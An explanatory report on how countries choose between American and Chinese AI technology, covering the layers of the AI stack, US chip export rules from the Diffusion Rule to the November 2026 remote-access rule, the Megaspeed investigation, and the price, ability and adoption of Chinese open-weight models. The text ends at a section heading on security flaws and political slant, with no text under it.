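# Countries choosing between American and Chinese AI technology

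## What an AI stack is and what a country chooses

The artificial intelligence (AI) stack is the chain of inputs that a service such as a chatbot depends on: minerals and electricity, chips, data centres and the cloud companies that rent them out, a trained model, and the application on the user's screen. American and Chinese companies supply much of it, and both governments have the legal means to stop them from supplying a particular country. Any other country that wants AI in its hospitals or tax offices has to decide whose chips, data centres and models to use, and what it would do if a supplier stopped.

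Definitions of the AI stack differ slightly. Jensen Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, divides it into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Huang heads Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and has an interest in every country building data centres. The US government's definition, set out in New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy*, omits energy and includes data pipelines and security measures because it describes a package for export. Huang's five layers are adequate for comparing countries if minerals are added to energy at the bottom.

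### Who leads each layer

China controls the processing of critical minerals, according to *Visions of Sovereign AI*. Electricity, by contrast, mostly has to come from the country where the data centre stands. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a billion-dollar data centre in Kenya. The project stalled when Kenya's own government balked at the financial guarantees and energy commitments, as Amaka Yvonne Onyemenam reported for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in July 2026.

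The chip layer has the fewest suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. American companies design most of those chips, and Huawei is their main Chinese challenger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures chip output in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It estimates that Nvidia's output in 2026 will equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 880,000, less than 4 per cent as much.

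Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) has gone into data centres in the United States and about 10 per cent into data centres in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including machines in other countries.

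Virtually all the top-ranked models come from American and Chinese companies too. The American models lead by a margin that depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Hacking is a demanding test, and the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of the gap in ordinary office work. For applications, the best available measure is revenue, though it includes income from the models themselves. By Epoch AI's count, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

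### Closed and open-weight models

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers or those of licensed partners, and customers send questions and get answers over the internet without receiving the file. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone with enough hardware can then download it, run it and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own data.

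Nobody can recall weights once a user has downloaded them, because running a model requires only the file, suitable chips and freely available software, with no contact with the developer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. Running the model is harder, because the weights alone would fill the memory of ten of Huawei's newest chips. If Moonshot deleted the download page, or the Chinese government ordered it to, a copy on a disk in Nairobi would still work.

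A developer can stop publishing fixes or release the next version as a closed model, and the downloaded copy then slowly falls behind. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict later generations of its firms' models. They also cite reports from July 2026 that the US government was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, so either government could restrict access. They advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them, and not to count on a download site staying up.

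### Owning, hosting and renting chips

A country can use advanced chips by buying them, letting a foreign company run them on its soil, or renting time on them in a data centre abroad. Renting from abroad, known as remote access, means the country doesn't have to import chips or build a data centre. But it also gives the country the least control, because the chips, the operator and often the data are under another state's law.

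Governments often require local hosting for sensitive data, which puts the machines inside the country but gives it less control than it appears to. Yasmine Abdillahi, in an Atlantic Council article of July 2026, explains that American export control law generally attaches to the technology and the company, so an order to an American parent company can reach a server it runs in Africa. *Sovereign AI* (2025) notes that requiring data to be stored at home does not remove any dependence on foreign cloud services, interfaces and models.

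A country that owns its chips doesn't need a foreign operator, but its data centres still depend on the manufacturer for software, updates and security fixes. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, tracks 185 sovereign AI projects, which are state efforts to control some or all of the AI stack a country relies on. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The index concludes that replacing an American cloud with a national data centre shifts the dependence to another layer of American technology. That is true, but a supplier can act on some layers much faster than on others, and for a government planning against a cut-off, that speed matters as much as the supplier's nationality.

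### How a supplier could cut a country off

Closed models are the part of the stack that a country can lose fastest. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, and usually had no claim under their contracts. More than a hundred American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos in late June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on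 1 July.

The damage was modest because Fable had been public for barely a week, as Abdillahi notes, and Anthropic's other models kept running. But the order showed that a government can cut off its allies' access to a closed model in an afternoon, without published criteria.

Onyemenam argues that American and Chinese models are now close to interchangeable for many public-sector uses in emerging markets, though she adds that this would no longer be true if the most advanced systems pulled far ahead. Switching models can take little work: a ministry would have to connect its application to the new model, test it again, and redo any fine-tuning. But moving to another American developer would not remove the risk of US restrictions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6,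 to vetted partners.

A cloud company can close an account just as quickly, and moving to another provider is expensive. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), an essential public service may have to rewrite its applications for a different interface, transfer large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities and monitor the service, rebuild its fine-tuned models and retrain its staff. For a national health service, that probably means many months of work. An application such as a hospital's record-keeping assistant can stop working because its vendor ends the subscription or because the model or cloud it runs on becomes unavailable.

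Governments control the supply of chips through export licences, the permission a seller needs before shipping a controlled item to a given country or user. A refusal stops the next delivery, but chips already installed keep working, so the country feels the loss over years, as demand outgrows its machines and broken parts aren't replaced. Withholding software updates would cause harm sooner, first by leaving security holes unpatched and later because the old software could not run new models.

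Changing chip supplier is difficult largely because of software. Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, its own programming platform, for which developers have spent two decades writing optimised code. According to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), leaving CUDA means rewriting code, losing those optimised libraries, and not knowing how well the new system will perform. Huawei has made switching easier with a plug-in that lets programs in PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, run on its Ascend chips, but Chinese developers still report serious trouble with Huawei's underlying software. A country might also add a second chip designer as insurance, but this helps little if both designers use the same factory in Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes this point about diversification in general.

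Restrictions on minerals act even more slowly, and indirectly. China introduced a licensing regime for rare-earth exports in 2025 and suspended it after talks with the United States that autumn. Such a regime first affects the few countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. A country that only imports finished chips would notice later, through shortages and higher prices, and changing supplier would help little because other chipmakers need the same materials.

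### A health ministry's chatbot

Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about vaccines and medicines in the national language, which the large developers serve poorly. It could rent an American closed model through a foreign cloud. It could buy American chips, install them in the country and run a Chinese open-weight model on them. Or it could run such a model on Huawei chips.

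| | American closed model, foreign cloud | Chinese open-weight model, American chips at home | Chinese open-weight model, Huawei chips at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who abroad could stop the service within a day | The US government, the developer or the cloud company | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who decides on more chips and spare parts | The cloud company and its suppliers | Nvidia and US export officials | Huawei and the Chinese government |
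| Who decides on the next version of the model | The developer and the US government | The developer and the Chinese government | The developer and the Chinese government |
| What the ministry keeps if it changes supplier | Its own data and test questions | The model and its language training | The model and its language training, if the model also runs on other chips |

The closed model is the quickest to start with. The ministry buys no hardware, pays by use, and may well get the most capable system. But patients' questions leave the country unless the cloud company has a local data centre, and if the ministry pays to teach the model the country's language, the improved model stays on someone else's machines.

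Running an open-weight model at home takes more money and more skill. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning a national-language model costs single-digit millions of dollars, and that domestic infrastructure for government and other critical users costs tens to low hundreds of millions, which the ministry would presumably help pay. The ministry would also need staff who can tell when the chatbot gives bad medical advice. Chinese models have content controls that reflect the Chinese government's interests, and the ministry would have to test for those as well. Researchers in the Emirates have already combined a Chinese model with American chips, building K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen and training it on Cerebras hardware. Countries can also choose an American open-weight model. Among the 25 national projects that disclose which open-weight model they started from, CNAS finds that 14 used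 Meta's Llama.

Epoch AI finds that Huawei's Ascend 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar, assuming prices of about $20,000 for the Huawei chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a chatbot writes out an answer, though the B300 does more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. Supply is a bigger problem for the ministry, because Epoch AI's estimates imply only about 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026 and demand inside China is strong. Huawei's chips are also not wholly Chinese at present, since the company still relies partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Using them with a Chinese model puts the chips and the model under the same government, which is the concentration of risk that the ministry would be avoiding if it had turned down the American cloud. A model that runs on both companies' chips would reduce that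 risk. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has built its models to do this, so the ministry could later move the same model to American chips if it obtained a licence for them.

In both versions run inside the country, the answer stays "nobody" only if the ministry keeps the chatbot independent of outsiders. If it connects the chatbot to a foreign search service, or lets an outside firm update it every week, it gives that service or firm a way to switch the chatbot off.

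### Hedging and blocs

The Chinese model on American chips is a small example of hedging, which means keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending on either. Many governments would like to do the same on a larger scale. "Everyone is hedging," a former Kazakh diplomat told the Associated Press for *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026). The US State Department has warned that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, while taking a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

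A bloc is a group of countries that share one power's AI stack and are shut out of the other's, or give it up. Buying nearly all its chips from Nvidia does not put a country in a bloc if it remains free to run Qwen, a Chinese model, on them. The country would join one if it had to give up Qwen to get the chips, or if China withheld its models from buyers of American hardware.

This raises two questions. The first is whether exclusive blocs of this kind are forming. The evidence is in licensing rules, the terms of data-centre deals and what governments buy. The second, more speculative question is whether blocs that each depend on one side's AI systems could turn into camps of people and states supporting rival AIs, if those systems came to pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend.

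## American export rules for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips need an export licence and who gets one. Under the rule it brought into force on 19 November 2026, companies in most countries can import advanced chips without a licence. Companies in the Gulf states, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Malaysia and some other countries need one, and China faces the tightest limits. A data centre anywhere also needs a licence if it uses the chips to provide a large amount of compute to Chinese companies.

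The rule replaces a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government never enforced. In the eighteen months between the two rules, foreign buyers had to base their plans on guidance notes, drafts and individual deals.

### How BIS measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets many of its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure that dates from its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Chips can perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length compensates for this. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

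Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, so the TPP is the same. The newer B300 has its highest TPP on 4-bit numbers, where about 15,000 trillion operations per second gives 60,000. Both speeds exclude the gain from a shortcut for calculations with many zeros, which BIS doesn't count. Both chips are far above a TPP of 4,800, where the strictest controls start.

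### The Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Until then, BIS had required licences for chip exports to China and several dozen other countries. The new rule covered most of the world. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as a tiered security framework for access to the most advanced technology.

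The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, made up the top tier. Their companies could buy chips almost without limit. The bottom tier was made up of Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, which could expect to be refused chips. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Brazil and the Emirates.

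A buyer in the middle tier could import a small number of chips each year without a licence. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) puts the allowance at 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, which would have covered most universities and hospitals. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of about 50,000 H100s up to the end of 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security.

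Data-centre companies could avoid the national caps by passing a security review and becoming "validated end users". A validated company from a top-tier country could keep up to 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country and up to 25 per cent outside the top tier in total. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A validated company from the middle tier could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that chips bought under these authorisations would not count against the host country's cap. An American cloud company could therefore have kept building in Brazil after Brazilian companies had used up the country's cap.

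The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not open-weight models. A developer would have needed a licence to store a covered model's weights on a server in most middle-tier countries, though customers there could still have used the model over the internet.

Allies objected to the ranking as well as the caps. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and seventeen in the middle, although the EU is a single market. The European Commission complained on the day the White House announced the rule. Nvidia and Oracle argued that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones. Both companies stood to lose sales, but the Trump administration came to share part of their view. When BIS dropped the rule, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving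 them second-tier status.

### Eighteen months without a settled policy

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software, or that its manufacturers had made them with American equipment, in breach of export rules. Anyone who bought or used the chips without permission, in any country, might be breaking those rules too. BIS at first said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world was a violation, but soon softened this to a warning about the risk. Even the softer version gave a health ministry that wanted to run its chatbot on Huawei chips a reason to hesitate, because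 the ministry's contractors and banks might have American business to protect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule but left its text in the regulations, which caused confusion about older controls. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China had needed a licence for advanced chips even if it was operating in another country, such as Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether it still applied, as Holland & Knight (2026) explains. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

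Meanwhile the administration had relaxed its controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse a licence to export chips within certain limits to China and Macau. BIS now judges those applications case by case. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory, falls within the limits, but the B300 does not. BIS also requires that the sale not divert factory capacity from American customers, that the buyer have adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

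Reuters reported that same month that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let H200s in. China has its own reasons to limit purchases of American chips, above all to give Huawei a market at home, so American licensing only partly determines what Chinese companies buy.

In early 2026, the administration considered a draft rule for other countries that would have tied very large purchases of chips to investment in the United States. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia had promised similar investment alongside their own chip deals. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March. Most middle-tier countries therefore had no cap or licence requirement until November, but they had no assurance that this would last.

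### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In 2025, Tom's Hardware reported allegations that Megaspeed had helped China obtain $2 billion worth of processors. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and of suspicions that some of the chips went to China.

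If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, it needed a licence for every advanced chip it bought after November 2023. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) told the Commerce Secretary that Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia replied that Megaspeed was owned entirely by a company outside China, had no Chinese shareholders, and had shown no signs of diverting chips.

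If Nvidia was right about who owned Megaspeed, the company could legally buy the chips, keep them in Southeast Asia and rent them to Chinese customers. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Until November 2026, American rules therefore did not stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to a company that could not import them, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipping the chips on to China without a licence would have been illegal whoever owned Megaspeed.

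American officials became suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026). That June, officials inspected the company in Singapore with local law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive (CNA, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). The US Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. Singapore had opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Investigations continue, but Singapore's police have found no offence. They have warned Huang and barred her from returning (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026).

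The case became a political scandal in November 2026. BIS has issued a new rule, and House Democrats are asking for records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

After two years, investigators have not publicly established where Megaspeed's chips went. Tracking chips after a sale is evidently difficult, even with help from the host country's police. BIS punishes smuggling when it can prove it. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor smuggling to China in the twelve months to May 2026, but found that the smuggling continued. A licence requirement lets BIS question a buyer before the chips leave, which explains some of the requirement's appeal after the Megaspeed case.

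### The rule of November 2026

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restores the licence requirements that applied to several dozen countries before the Diffusion Rule. It also extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says pose a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

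Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a licence in these five countries, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. Amazon or Microsoft can therefore keep installing Nvidia chips in data centres in Brazil without a licence, while a Brazilian cloud company has to apply for one. The Diffusion Rule had favoured American cloud companies in a similar way. Such a country can still have plenty of advanced chips on its soil, but it will find it easier to host an American operator, which the US government can give orders to, than to own the chips.

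Another part of the rule applies worldwide, including in countries whose companies need no licence to import chips. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre if the seller knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or a social media app shows its users.

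A data centre's owner or operator needs a licence once the centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it bought its chips before finding those customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers.

Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Under the rule, those that don't get one risk "future export restrictions". They could presumably keep running their existing machines but might be refused the next generation. BIS also makes claims about whether such services were legal before November. Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable, given the earlier advice that renting out compute was not an export.

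BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system, which gives governments that want American chips a reason to police their own data centres.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to have advanced chips made abroad. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and therefore controlled, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in one of those countries. The change targets companies that might use foreign factories to get around the limits on finished chips, but it could also slow legitimate designers there.

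Finally, the rule deletes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Companies in India, Poland or Kenya therefore face far looser terms than the Biden administration had planned, with no national cap and no need for a licence unless they serve Chinese customers on a large scale. However, deleting the control on weights does not make closed models any safer from a sudden cut-off. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its best models in June 2026, a year after BIS stopped enforcing that control.

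### How many chips the threshold allows

A data centre can provide Chinese companies with about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) before it needs a licence. For B300s, the number is 200 (12,000,000 ÷ 60,000), fewer than three of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. The threshold is much lower than the amounts in the Diffusion Rule, though those applied to what a buyer or country could import rather than what a data centre could provide to particular customers.

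| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: licence-free imports per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 450 |
| Diffusion Rule: basic cap for a middle-tier country to the end of 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 13,000 |
| November 2026: compute provided to Chinese companies without a licence | 12,000,000 | 758 | 200 |

BIS says that the aim is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models. The threshold is low enough to do this for the largest models. At 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit calculations, a typical rate in training, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. The threshold is not low enough to stop companies from training smaller models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, its model of December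 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. That would take about five months on 758 H100s.

A Chinese company might also rent from several data centres, each below the threshold. BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work between them as one. Unconnected sites appear to count separately, but they would be of limited use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A company that only runs a finished model, however, can send one user's question to Thailand and the next to Brazil. The threshold is therefore better suited to limiting training than to stopping Chinese companies from serving foreign customers on American chips. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests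 that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up sites.

### Whether the controls keep buyers or lose them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the US government to spreading American technology abroad as well as protecting it. Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, think these aims conflict, because customers who cannot get American chips, or cannot count on getting them next year, will turn to Huawei.

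So far Huawei has not had enough chips to take many of those customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 production would fill the basic Diffusion Rule caps of only 17 of the more than one hundred countries in the middle tier, and Chinese companies want most of those chips themselves. A government that rejects American conditions may therefore have to do without advanced chips for some time.

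This explains why buyers have stayed with Nvidia, but it doesn't show that the controls keep them there. Most would probably choose Nvidia without any controls, because of its software and performance. Better evidence of the controls' effect comes from governments that changed their behaviour to obtain chips. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia, for example, accepted security conditions in return for approvals. The controls gave the United States bargaining power, at least with buyers that wanted many chips quickly.

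Most of the evidence that controls drive buyers away comes from China. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. He had an interest in looser rules, and American policy explains only part of the fall because the Chinese government has also pushed its companies towards domestic chips. Still, the controls gave Huawei many customers who could not buy Nvidia's best products, and the money and experience it gains from them should help it export later.

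Outside China, the main problem so far is uncertainty. A Brazilian company that began planning a data centre in January 2025 first faced a national cap, then no licence requirement, and now has to apply for a licence. It can't easily switch to Huawei, but it has good reason to keep its software compatible with other chips.

The November rule could also create some demand for Chinese chips in places that had little before. A Thai data-centre company whose biggest customers are Chinese, for example, can apply for a licence, reduce that business below the threshold, or serve those customers on Huawei hardware. The 2025 guidance on Ascend chips makes the Huawei option legally risky, and the shortage of chips makes it slow, but both obstacles could shrink. The rule is only weeks old, so orders from Southeast Asia in 2027 will be the first real evidence of whether demand is growing.

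The controls seem to have driven few customers outside China away from American chipmakers so far, mainly because Huawei has too few chips to sell. That could change within a few years if Huawei's production grows quickly. The controls restrict how much compute a data centre can provide to Chinese companies, but they don't create a bloc, because a country can buy American chips without giving up Chinese technology. For example, a hospital in São Paulo can still run Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia hardware.

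## Chinese open-weight models and who uses them

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), all Chinese companies, publish the weights of many of their best models. Alibaba's open Qwen models, for example, cost nothing to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. In September 2026, Chinese models handled more than half the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent access to models from many companies. Other measures put the Chinese share lower, and American developers still earn far more revenue.

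### Why the developers publish their weights

American chip controls and China's smaller capital markets pushed Chinese developers towards open models, according to CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026). A company that sells a closed model needs enough chips to run it for all its customers. A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips will struggle to do that worldwide. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own chips.

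Publishing a model's weights also helps a latecomer compete with established American services. A bank that already pays OpenAI has little reason to send its data to an unfamiliar Chinese company, but its engineers can try a free model on the bank's own computers without sending data to anyone.

The shortage of capital has eased for some of these companies. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July. These figures come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. Shareholders who paid such prices will presumably want more income than free downloads bring in, so other companies could keep their next models closed, as Baidu already does with ERNIE 5.0, one of China's largest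 models.

### Price, licence and ability

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and an MIT licence, as Rong Zhihui notes in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). The licence lets anyone use, alter and resell the model, provided they keep the copyright notice.

Customers who don't want to run V4 Pro themselves can pay DeepSeek $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. (A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) OpenAI charges $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI (2026) chose as the nearest American equivalent. Models differ in how many tokens they need to answer, so CAISI compared the total cost of tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

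The cost advantage of Chinese models is recent. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. Chinese models have a clearer cost advantage over the leading closed models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, costs roughly half as much to run as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

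How much ability a customer gives up for the saving depends on the task. CAISI's percentage scores from July 2026 show almost no gap in school mathematics and a wide one in long programming tasks:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for schools (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 |
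| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 |

CAISI combines such scores using a method from exam statistics, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ and assumes the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then compares the Chinese model's ability with those of earlier American models. V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier by this method. GLM-5.2 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

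V4 Pro is only about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own tests. The estimates differ partly because CAISI's tests include unpublished ones, such as PortBench, so developers can't have trained on the answers. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores, so its estimate is probably better.

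Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether it could turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so in about 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3's result was still the best for an open-weight model at the time, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

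Both sides have since released better models. DeepSeek released a new one in mid-October (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*). On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models with two to three trillion parameters.

### What the adoption figures count

CNN reports that Chinese models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose from less than 15 per cent to over 54 per cent in the year to September 2026. OpenRouter measures usage in tokens, and its customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models and compare prices. The figure excludes people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy from OpenAI or through Microsoft's cloud, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

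A share of tokens also differs from a share of spending. If an American token on OpenRouter cost five times as much as a Chinese one on average, Chinese models with 54 per cent of the tokens would account for 54 ÷ (54 + 46 × 5), or 19 per cent, of spending. Some of that money would go to hosting companies outside China, because anyone with enough chips can rent out an open-weight model.

Downloads from Hugging Face, the largest library of open models, are one measure of use among people who run models themselves. By late 2025, Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family, and Chinese models made up more than 45 per cent of downloads among the leading open models, as Onyemenam wrote for the Atlantic Council. But downloads don't show how many people use a model, because a company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times as they restart, and a single copy in a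 government data centre can serve a million people. Small models also get many downloads because they fit on an ordinary computer. The 45 per cent figure covers only open models, so it can't show whether they are taking customers from closed ones.

People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from. Counting these derivatives shows which models developers adapt. But the count includes abandoned experiments and leaves out versions that companies keep private. It also gives a student's weekend project the same weight as K2 Think in the United Arab Emirates or the Qwen-based version of SEA-LION, Singapore's language model for Southeast Asia.

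Governments seem to have adopted Chinese models more slowly than developers, since more than half the national projects in CNAS's index that name their open-weight model started from Llama. Many of those projects probably began when Llama was the obvious choice, so projects from the next few years will be better evidence of which models governments prefer. Among companies, CNN names Airbnb, DoorDash and Shopify as users of Chinese models, but large firms often use several models at once and may give the Chinese ones only simple work.

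Eric Olander, who edits the China-Global South Project, a research organisation, expects the AI market to resemble the smartphone market, where Apple has fewer users than its rivals but takes most of the profit. In his view, American AI companies will likely make most of the profit while Chinese ones gain more users. The revenue figures fit his comparison so far. But for a country worried about dependence, the number of hospitals and tax offices that rely on a model matters more than its developer's profit.

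### Security flaws and political slant

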